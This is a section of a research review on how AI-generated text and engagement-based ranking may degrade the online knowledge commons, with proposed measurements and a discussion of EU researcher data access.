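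In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six common fears about AI-generated text. They drew 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, aiming for 10,000 pages a month and taking no more than one from any site. They kept only English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words or more, and used Pangram's detector to estimate how much of the text AI had written or edited. They checked whether six measures of the pages rose or fell with the monthly AI share. They also surveyed 853 US adults, putting each fear to about 300 of them.

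| Feared change | Adults who agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of ideas | 61% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 |
| More false information | 75% | Share of factual claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 |
| Artificially cheerful writing | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 |
| Fewer links to sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
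| Longer, emptier text | 61% | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 |
| Loss of individual styles | 83% | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 |

Only the correlations for similarity in meaning and positive tone were statistically significant. (The published survey percentages for false information add up to 110, so the 75% may be wrong.)

The result for false information is weaker than it looks because few claims were checked. Fifty people each checked up to five claims from each of five articles, for a maximum of 1,250 verdicts, or about 38 a month. If 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on AI pages were false, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 6.75% as the AI share rose from zero to 35%. But with 38 claims a month, chance would typically move the monthly rate by almost 4 percentage points. The expected correlation between the AI share and the rate of false claims would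 be about 0.13, and with 33 months of data it would have to be about 0.34 to be statistically significant. AI pages could therefore have twice the rate of false claims that human pages have without the study detecting the difference, though it would probably have detected a much larger one.

The study also counted a claim as false only if a checker found reliable evidence against it. Checkers could mark other claims as lacking enough evidence, and invented details about obscure subjects would often be marked that way.

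The evidence on variety is better. On a scale where 1 means identical, AI pages had an average similarity in meaning to one another of 0.070, which is 33% higher than the 0.053 among other pages. The effect on the whole pool is smaller. If the similarity between an AI page and a human page is halfway between those figures, a 35% AI share raises the overall average by about 12%, from 0.053 to 0.059. AI pages also had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others.

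Subject matter could explain part of both differences. He and Govindan found that mostly AI-written sites more often had a clear financial motive, and two plumbers' pages will be similar and cheerful whether people or AI write them. The monthly correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because the AI share rose throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose. The finding of no significant loss of style is also weak, because three-letter sequences capture little of tone or sentence structure.

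Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages regardless of how many people saw them, so their results don't show whether engagement ranking contributed to the cheerfulness. They suggest it comes from the models' own tendency to flatter and be too optimistic.

### Whether AI help makes people's work more alike

Experiments can give everyone the same task, which removes differences in topic. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI, and found that the AI users' work was more alike. The conference paper on this analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time.

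An earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations. The size of the loss probably depends on the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people generated ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and a weaker one when the task was open-ended.

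Variety also depends on how much people change what the AI gives them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomized trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use an OpenAI model. The model's full drafts were strikingly similar, and many stories began with the narrator waking up. Most participants edited the drafts or asked for changes, which restored much of the variety. On most measures, though, the final texts were still more alike than those by people without AI.

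The trials also varied the reward, offering some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among AI users, those offered the originality bonus copied less of the model's text and wrote more varied pieces, though still less varied than those of people writing alone. The difference was significant only in the larger trial. The originality bonus went to the best few entries, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may have caused some of the effect.

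Neither trial included a ranker, but the result matters for feeds because a ranker also sets rewards. Ranking by engagement could reward originality if audiences tire of familiar posts, or add to the sameness that AI already causes if copying a popular format is the safest way to get views. In the *CHASE* simulation, 20 rounds of imitating the winners made documents hardly more alike, so the second outcome is not inevitable.

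Some studies found no loss of variety, or a loss in only some respects. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 students write essays on technical topics. A detector flagged a share of text as AI-generated that was 22 percentage points higher in the group that could use AI, but that group's essays were no more alike than the control group's, perhaps partly because most of the AI users had ChatGPT explain things rather than write for them. Students on the same topic also received the same introductory reading, so even the unaided essays may have had a lot in common.

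*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI help made them more alike in some respects but more varied in others, such as the number of perspectives. With a more specific prompt, the same model increased the variety in depth of argument instead of reducing it. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, researchers prompted a model to take on ten different personas, and writers' stories did not become less diverse when they used the resulting plots. Sameness therefore results partly from many people using one model in its default form.

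Variety in wording can also hide sameness in ideas. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, and readers rated them as more creative. Three controlled experiments confirmed that AI use produced this combination. This combination resembles the pattern on the web, where similarity in meaning rose with the share of AI-generated text but the measure of style showed no clear change.

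Rewriting by a model can also reduce variety in style. According to Nature Asia, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite thousands of human texts. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, although the rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. Nobody edited the rewrites, so they are more comparable to Jo and Raghavan's raw drafts than to their finished texts.

### Whether the effect lasts

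Even the purely human part of the commons would lose variety if people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks for a week, and about half of them used ChatGPT on the middle five days. Before the experiment, ideas in the two groups were about equally similar, at 0.35 and 0.36. Thirty days after it ended, when everyone thought of uses for a sponge unaided, similarity was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others.

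That is a small difference from one task, and the researchers compared many pairs of ideas from the same few people. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect across several studies, but told Dolan (2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*) that the evidence was preliminary. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the essays students wrote unaided a week later no longer contained the extra text flagged as AI-generated. A lasting effect on ideas is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for an effect during use.

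### The collapse of Stack Overflow

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has fallen by more than 99% since early 2014. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports more than 200,000 questions a month at that time and 3,862 in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year before. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports a further fall to 1,442 in July 2026.

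The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out that this decline began around 2014, so AI did not start it, but the decline was slow at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research on about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. If those were nearly all the questions asked, the site averaged about 130,000 a month in those years, which implies a fall of roughly 6% a year from the 2014 level. A fall of 78% in one year is too steep to be a continuation of that trend.

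Estimates of ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow vary. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, list one study that found a 25% fall in activity compared with other websites and another that found an average fall of 14%. A comparison with other websites also includes the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) notes, for example, that the site restricted AI-written posts immediately after ChatGPT's release. However, *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that posts about the most widely used programming languages fell the most. Chatbots have the most examples to learn from in those languages, so this pattern fits AI as a cause better than a general dislike of the site.

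At first, the commons may have lost mainly routine questions. In the research that Knowledge at Wharton describes, questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 a month. That gain can't have lasted, because by July 2026 the site was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total. Its archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still available, but it won't cover future software.

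The contributions of the people who stayed may also be becoming less independent of AI. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) followed 9,573 regular authors on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. After ChatGPT's release, their use of words typical of language models rose more on sites with more computer code, although this pattern was statistically significant on only one of the measures.

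Engagement ranking probably did not cause the collapse. Programmers can now get an answer from a chatbot, often inside the program where they write code, without visiting the site. This harms the commons without involving engagement ranking, but it could still affect later models, which will have fewer new human answers to learn from. Neha Sharma, one of the researchers in the Wharton article, says AI systems are "thinning the source that created them".

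### Why Reddit did not follow

Reddit communities where people ask for information did not suffer the same early loss. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 of these communities, such as those for legal advice or technical support, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. Relative to the hobby communities, posts in the informational ones rose by 5.1% in December 2022 to May 2023 compared with the same months a year earlier. The results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

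AI posts could have hidden a fall in human posts, so the researchers ran an AI detector on 274,411 posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024 and 2025. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities. A difference of 5.1 points would have been needed to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported for Reddit. The share of AI-written comments rose no more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities.

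Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their comparison of post counts at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. The method still produced differences between types of community as large as the published effects of ChatGPT. For example, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities after the launch (p = 0.002). Those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, so the fall alone is not clear evidence of substitution.

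This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates from ChatGPT's first months, including those for Stack Overflow. It doesn't undermine the evidence that something new happened there later, since a drift of 18% a year is far smaller than a fall of 78%. The main Reddit result also covers only the first six months, when fewer people used chatbots and the models were much weaker. A change in Reddit's engagement ranking could not easily explain that result, because a sitewide change would have affected both groups of communities.

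### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia has lost readers to AI answers, though it is less clear that it has lost editors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. Google introduced them for all US users in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025 at the earliest. The study therefore compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024.

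Average search visits per article fell by 15.7% in English after the launch, but they also fell by 10.8% in German. The effect is the difference between the two:

0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

AI Overviews appear to have cut search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5.5%. The same comparison with French Wikipedia gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. About two thirds of the fall in English visits would probably have happened without AI Overviews, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made their effect look three times as large.

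The effect on people who saw the answers was probably larger than 5.5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the answers affected nobody elsewhere, US search visits fell by 12% to 14%. That estimate is probably too high, because Google extended the feature to other countries the same year.

Fewer visits to Wikipedia could eventually mean fewer editors, because people have to visit the site to edit it. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, articles resembling its output lost more views than other articles. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive. Commercial publishers also lose income when they lose visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an industry survey in which the median publisher had 10% fewer visits from Google search over eight weeks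 in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so AI may have caused only part of the drop.

As with Stack Overflow, the harm comes from direct answers, not from a feed that ranks by engagement. AI Overviews can even help a site that they link to often. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which the feature increased comments by 12% in Reddit communities that Google indexes.

### What people say about slop

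Many users blame ranking for the AI content they see. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) sorted 516 Reddit posts and comments by theme. All contained the phrase "AI slop" and dated from January 2023 to October 2025, and each could have more than one theme.

| Theme | Posts and comments |
|---|---|
| Defects in the content, such as distorted bodies, cruelty or false claims | 305 |
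| Platforms and algorithms that spread it | 110 |
| Resistance, including blame, boycotts and warnings | 103 |
| Entertainment, including nostalgia for the older internet | 80 |

Within the second theme, 43 posts complained of feeds full of repetitive content and 30 of losing control over what they saw. Some users said they had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times without effect. Another 19 posts described bots or algorithms amplifying slop. One user had found the same bot comment under two videos, with thousands of likes. Some users described a loop in which bots engage with AI content, the ranker counts this as human interest, and the platform shows the content to more people.

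This is evidence only of what people believe, because Li and Banks did not measure how often platforms recommended AI content or whether the likes were fake. They also found posts by searching for a derogatory term, partly in communities that exist to mock AI content, so the sample can't show how common these beliefs are. Even so, 68 of the posts expressed enjoyment, more than three times as many as described amplification. The beliefs do have some basis. Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, has said that the platform treats slop the same way as human content, so likes and shares from any source could spread it.

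Some users also feared that slop would crowd out human creators. On CGTrader, human creators still earn nearly all of the revenue, but that share doesn't show whether their income shrank or some of them quit. Li and Banks point out that creators who depend on a platform for visibility may feel unable to avoid AI, even if they dislike it as viewers. If so, they would adopt AI rather than leave, and a count of active creators wouldn't reflect the change.

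Beliefs about AI content can do harm even if they are wrong. Dolezal and colleagues warn that people who expect falsehoods everywhere may stop trusting accurate pages too. The commons would then be less useful to them even if it stayed accurate. In the survey, people who seldom used AI were more likely than regular users to believe in the six fears (88% versus 76% of those who took a side).

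## Measurements that would show a misaligned equilibrium

Researchers have studied the four links mostly on different platforms and in different years, but the claim that a misaligned equilibrium exists is about the whole loop on one platform. Six kinds of measurement could together confirm or refute it.

### Exposure at equal quality

The amplification ratio can mislead when AI and human items differ in quality. Suppose a site has 200 items:

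| | Items | Views per item |
|---|---|---|
| Good, by people | 80 | 100 |
| Good, by AI | 20 | 120 |
| Poor, by people | 20 | 10 |
| Poor, by AI | 80 | 12 |

AI supplies half of the items and gets 29% of the views, so the ratio of its view share to its item share is 0.58. The ratio is below 1 because most AI items are poor. But the site still favours AI content, since AI items get 20% more views than human items of the same quality.

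A fairer test would draw a random sample of published items each month and have raters judge their quality without knowing who made them or how well they did. Researchers would then compare how often feeds displayed AI and human items of similar quality. They should count these impressions rather than views, because views also depend on what the audience chooses to watch. Ibrahim and Girmay note that only a platform's own logs can separate the two.

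A platform can also keep a random group of users on unranked feeds. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues that used such a group to estimate that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. For AI content, the equivalent measure is AI's share of ranked feeds divided by its share of unranked ones. Calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing how much AI content the whole platform holds.

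The Twitter study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and amplification, so the answer can depend on whether researchers compare groups or accounts. For AI content, the danger is that one content farm may own thousands of similar posts. The standard correction is

effective sample = posts / (1 + (posts per account − 1) × correlation within accounts)

With 1,000 accounts, 100 posts each and a correlation of 0.3, a sample of 100,000 posts is worth only about 3,300 independent ones.

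If the loop exists, AI items should get more impressions than human items of equal quality, and this advantage should grow as operators learn what the ranker rewards. An advantage that stays near zero would be evidence against the loop. A large but steady advantage would suggest source bias without a growing loop.

### Whether engagement still tracks quality

If creators learn to raise engagement with tricks, engagement should become a worse guide to quality. To test this on a real platform, researchers could take a random sample of new items every few months, show each one to randomly chosen users to measure its engagement rate, and have other people rate its quality. The random display matters because the ranker has already selected the items in ordinary feeds, and that selection can hide the relationship between engagement and quality.

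The samples would have to be large. In *CHASE*, the simulation in which creators copied winning documents, the correlation between a document's fit to the ranker and its judged quality fell from about 0.12 to 0.05. Researchers would need more than 3,000 rated items at the start and as many at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. Detecting a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would take about 1,500 items each time.

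Noisier ratings can produce a fall on their own, since

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences. If fluent AI text makes quality harder to judge and reliability drops from 0.8 to 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear to fall from 0.18 to 0.14.

A control can detect this. Gao and colleagues ran a version of *CHASE* in which the ranking continued but nobody rewrote the documents, and the similarity between documents stayed the same. A platform could likewise keep a fixed set of old items and have new users and raters assess them in every round. If the correlation falls for the old items too, the audience or the raters have changed, and creators may not have caused the decline.

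Average quality needs tracking too, because if every item became excellent, quality would hardly vary and its correlation with engagement would disappear. The sign of damage is a correlation that falls only among new items while the items in people's feeds get worse. If the correlation holds steady, or falls while the quality of what people see improves, this part of the claim fails.

### Changing the objective for whole markets

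Platforms usually test a new ranking by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. This design can't show how creators would respond, because both groups of users draw on the same pool of content.

Suppose a creator can make either bait or careful work at the same cost. If everyone sees the old ranking, bait gets 100 views and careful work gets 60. If everyone sees the new ranking, bait gets 40 and careful work gets 70.

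| Share of users with the new ranking | Views for bait | Views for careful work | What the creator makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | Bait |
| 5% | 97 | 60.5 | Bait |
| 50% | 70 | 65 | Bait |
| 100% | 40 | 70 | Careful work |

When the platform tests the new ranking on half of the users, the creator keeps making bait, so both groups choose from a pool of bait. Views fall by 60% in the group with the new ranking, and the content doesn't improve. If everyone got the new ranking, views would fall by only 30% and all the bait would disappear, so the test overstates the loss of views and fails to detect the improvement in content.

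In this example, creators switch only when more than 57% of their audience has the new ranking. The test would also fail if creators adapted gradually, because the content would improve equally for both groups and the difference between them would remain zero. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one group's treatment affects the other group's outcome.

One solution is to assign the new ranking to whole markets, such as countries or language communities, where creators get most of their views from inside the market. But there are few such markets. Suppose ten get the new ranking and ten don't, and that even without it, changes in average quality on a five-point scale would vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The experiment could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 points or more.

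Platforms have far more creators than markets, so researchers could also change the ranking formula for posts by randomly chosen creators. But these creators compete with everyone else for places in the feed, so one group's gain may be the other's loss, much as advertisers in Meta's test may have competed for the same clicks. Researchers could estimate this effect by applying the new formula to 10% of creators in some markets and 60% in others, then checking whether the remaining creators do worse in the 60% markets.

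Either experiment would have to run for months, because creators need time to notice the change and may misread it. Researchers should measure the new content creators publish, including items that few people see. A growing gap in bait, false claims or range of subjects between engagement-ranked markets and the others would be strong evidence for link 2. If creators publish much the same things everywhere and only the feeds differ, ranking changes exposure without changing what the commons contains.

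### Changing it back

A difference between markets would show that the objective matters, but the poor state could still be temporary. To test whether it is stable, a platform could disturb it without changing the objective, for example by deleting the bait once or by paying some creators to do careful work for three months. If the state is stable, the bait will return to its old level after the deletion or when the payments stop. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly suggest that a one-time correction to make a recommender fairer may not last, because the feedback that caused the problem continues.

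Restoring an earlier objective tests whether the damage is reversible. Suppose a platform increases the weight on replies, bait spreads, and the platform then restores the old weight. If the content recovers, the platform can undo the harm whenever it chooses. But if careful creators have left or users have stopped looking for good work, the content may stay poor even under the old weight. This can happen in the audience-selectivity model because, under some conditions, it has two stable outcomes, and which one the market reaches depends on where it starts.

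Slow recovery can look like no recovery in a short study. If 80% of the damage remains after each month, half of it is gone after about three months. If 95% remains after each month, it takes more than 13 months for half to go, and only 14% of the recovery would happen during a three-month study.

The test should also measure the platform's income. If the platform earned more in the markets with the new objective, the old objective would be a mistake that the company had reason to correct, so the old state would not be an equilibrium. The claim therefore requires that bait return after a clean-up, decline when the objective changes for a whole market, and earn the platform more than the alternative. If a clean-up lasted, that would count against stability.

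### Tests on training data and later models

For the generator's half of link 4, developers first need to know how much AI text their training data contains. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, developed a test for whole collections of text, so that errors about single documents partly average out. It uses three statistics:

- the variety of the vocabulary
- how steeply the frequency of phrases drops from common to rare
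- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is, since they tend to disagree less about AI text

The test compares these with a reference sample from before AI text was common:

score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the collection's three statistics, μ holds their averages in the reference sample, and Σ describes how they vary together. If the statistics were uncorrelated and lay 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

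Legal, clinical and computer-code collections are naturally repetitive, and a simple cutoff produced about four times the intended rate of false alarms. After Myakala and colleagues improved their estimate of Σ and set the cutoff using repeated samples of clean text, the rate came close to the target. The score also ranked collections by contamination when the AI text came from a held-out family of models. But in a small fine-tuning experiment, the researchers found no loss of accuracy from contamination. A high score is therefore a reason to check for damage, but it doesn't show that any has occurred.

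Detecting damage requires comparing models. The design proposed earlier, two otherwise identical models trained with and without recent AI text, would show the effect of contamination but not of engagement. A third model, trained on the same recent text but with popular items repeated in proportion to their views, would isolate the effect of engagement. With 2,000 human-written questions about rare subjects and scores near 40%, the standard error of the difference between two models would be at most about 1.5 percentage points, so the comparison could reliably detect a loss of 5 points but not 1 point.

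The test should measure changes within categories as well as count the categories. In the experiment where typical bags faded but the bag category survived, Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the core of the rare category ended below half of its original share. They also found a way to estimate the risk with less computation than repeatedly retraining a model through every round. They trained models for single rounds from different starting points, then used exact probabilities for the number of rare examples that would enter each new training set. For nine of ten simple generators, the forecast risk of failure after six rounds was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour drifted between rounds, it was off by 16.4. These generators produced points on a plane, so the method's accuracy for language models is unknown.

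If engagement-driven feedback harms later models, the model trained on recent text should score lower on questions about rare subjects than the model trained without it, and the model trained on popular text should score lower still. Equal scores on a large enough test would make serious harm of this kind unlikely.

### Users months later

Users could still be content with all of this, so showing misalignment requires measuring their welfare directly. Unlike the existing feed experiments, an experiment on whole markets would expose people to what creators made in response to the experiment, and researchers could follow up after three, six and twelve months.

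Researchers could show people posts they had clicked on weeks before and ask whether they would choose to spend time on them again. The answers would measure considered preferences, which clicks do not. Researchers could also test people's knowledge with questions about recent events and about false claims that had circulated, and ask how satisfied they were with the platform and the time they spent there.

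The surveys have to include people who leave. Suppose 100 users rate their satisfaction at 5 out of 10 on average, and the 20 who rated it 2 then quit. The average among the remaining 80 rises to 5.75, although nobody is happier.

Satisfaction also doesn't show whether people feel trapped. Researchers could ask users how much money they would need to give up a platform for a month, first if they left alone and then if everyone they knew left too. A user who would need $50 to leave alone but would pay $10 for everyone to leave is better off staying only because the others stay. Researchers could ask creators a similar question about giving up bait, alone or together with their rivals. Such answers would come close to measuring a misaligned equilibrium itself, though people may answer differently when real money is at stake.

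Higher engagement combined with less knowledge, or with more regret months later, would be evidence of a misaligned equilibrium. If people in engagement-ranked markets were as well informed and satisfied as people elsewhere, the equilibrium would not be misaligned by these measures, no matter how much of the content was AI-generated.

### Telling AI content and good content apart

Several of these tests require identifying AI content. Detectors miss more of it as models improve, so researchers would have to retest the detector on current models in every round.

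This problem affects the amplification ratio less, because a detector that misses the same fraction of published and displayed AI items lowers both shares by the same proportion. But the most popular AI posts may also be the hardest to recognise. If a detector catches 80% of AI items overall but only 50% when each item is weighted by its views, a true ratio of 1.2 will appear as 0.75.

Provenance labels, which record which tool made an item when it is created, would make detection unnecessary. Myakala and colleagues write that labels and generation logs are usually missing. Voluntary labels would help only partly, because content farms have the least reason to use them. Companies that run both a generator and a feed, as Meta does, could match each item from their own tools to its later impressions without a detector.

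Many items have both human and AI authors, so a yes-or-no label is too crude. A better scheme would separate unaided human work, human drafts that AI edited and AI drafts that a person edited. Researchers could then check whether the results depend on where they draw the line between human and AI work. A published item also doesn't show how heavily someone optimized it for engagement, though publishing tools and advertising systems may record how many versions an operator tried.

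There is no agreed measure of quality either. In *CHASE*, the judged quality of the web documents hardly changed, but answers written from them covered 14.6 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant points after 20 rounds. Researchers should therefore choose several measures in advance, covering at least accuracy, variety and usefulness, and report each separately, because a gain in polish could hide a loss of accuracy in a combined score.

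### Access to platform data

Platforms hold the impressions, the experimental results and the records of past ranking changes. Outsiders have less access than they once did. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The EU's Digital Services Act created a legal right to data from platforms and search engines that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population. According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to the list of covered services in August 2026. Ulrike Klinger of the University of Amsterdam explains that Article 40 of the act covers public data, such as posts, and non-public data, such as records of what people saw. Researchers apply to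 the platform for public data, but a national regulator must vet them before they can get non-public data, which most of these tests need.

No researcher had obtained non-public data this way by September 2026. The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that nobody had yet received any data. On 16 September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarized a talk in which Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said that regulators still had not approved any applications.

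The requirements are demanding. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team's request for TikTok data, filed on the portal's first day. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed five of seven conditions. Among other things, the researchers had not proved that they qualified for vetted status or explained their independence from commercial interests in enough detail. Bruns adds that each platform requires a separate application, which slows cross-platform comparisons, and that projects must concern a systemic risk to the EU. Peers lists harm to civic discourse and to public health among these risks. A study of false health claims would easily qualify, but a study of prose becoming monotonous might not.

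If regulators start approving applications, the data could be very useful. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers can request:

- Individual histories of exposure and engagement would allow a proper comparison of AI and human items of equal quality.
- The results of platforms' own A/B tests could show how far engagement and satisfaction diverge.
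- Dated records of changes to moderation systems would let researchers compare what creators made before and after a platform started to limit AI slop.

Under the regulation, commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, although they can lead to stricter security conditions. But researchers can request only data that exists. A platform that has never changed its objective for a whole market has no results to share, and researchers' right to data doesn't let them require an experiment. The regulation's examples also don't include generators' training data, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's new status will help with link 4.

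Public data is easier to get, but access varies. Bruns, drawing on reports from platforms and researchers, notes that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It also fined X, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's compliance plan (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

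Researchers could use public posts and their engagement counts to estimate the supply share and track what creators make, but they could not determine what each user saw. The European Commission (2025) says applicants must be independent from commercial interests. The companies behind the largest measurements of AI text in feeds would probably not qualify, because they sell AI detectors.

| Link | Best existing measurement | Missing measurement |
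|---|---|---|
| 1. The ranker favours some content over other content of similar worth | Milli and colleagues' comparison of ranked and chronological tweets by what readers wanted | Impressions of AI and human items of equal quality, over time |
| 2. Creators and generators adapt | Gao and colleagues' simulation of creators who copy winning documents | What real creators make after a platform changes its objective for whole markets, and after it changes back |
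| 3. The published pool changes | Visokay and colleagues' corrected count of AI text on the web | Accuracy, variety and human contributions in markets with different ranking objectives |
| 4. Later generators and rankers learn from the changed pool | Xing and colleagues' tests of models trained on popular posts | Rare knowledge in otherwise identical models trained without recent AI text, with it, and with popular items given extra weight |
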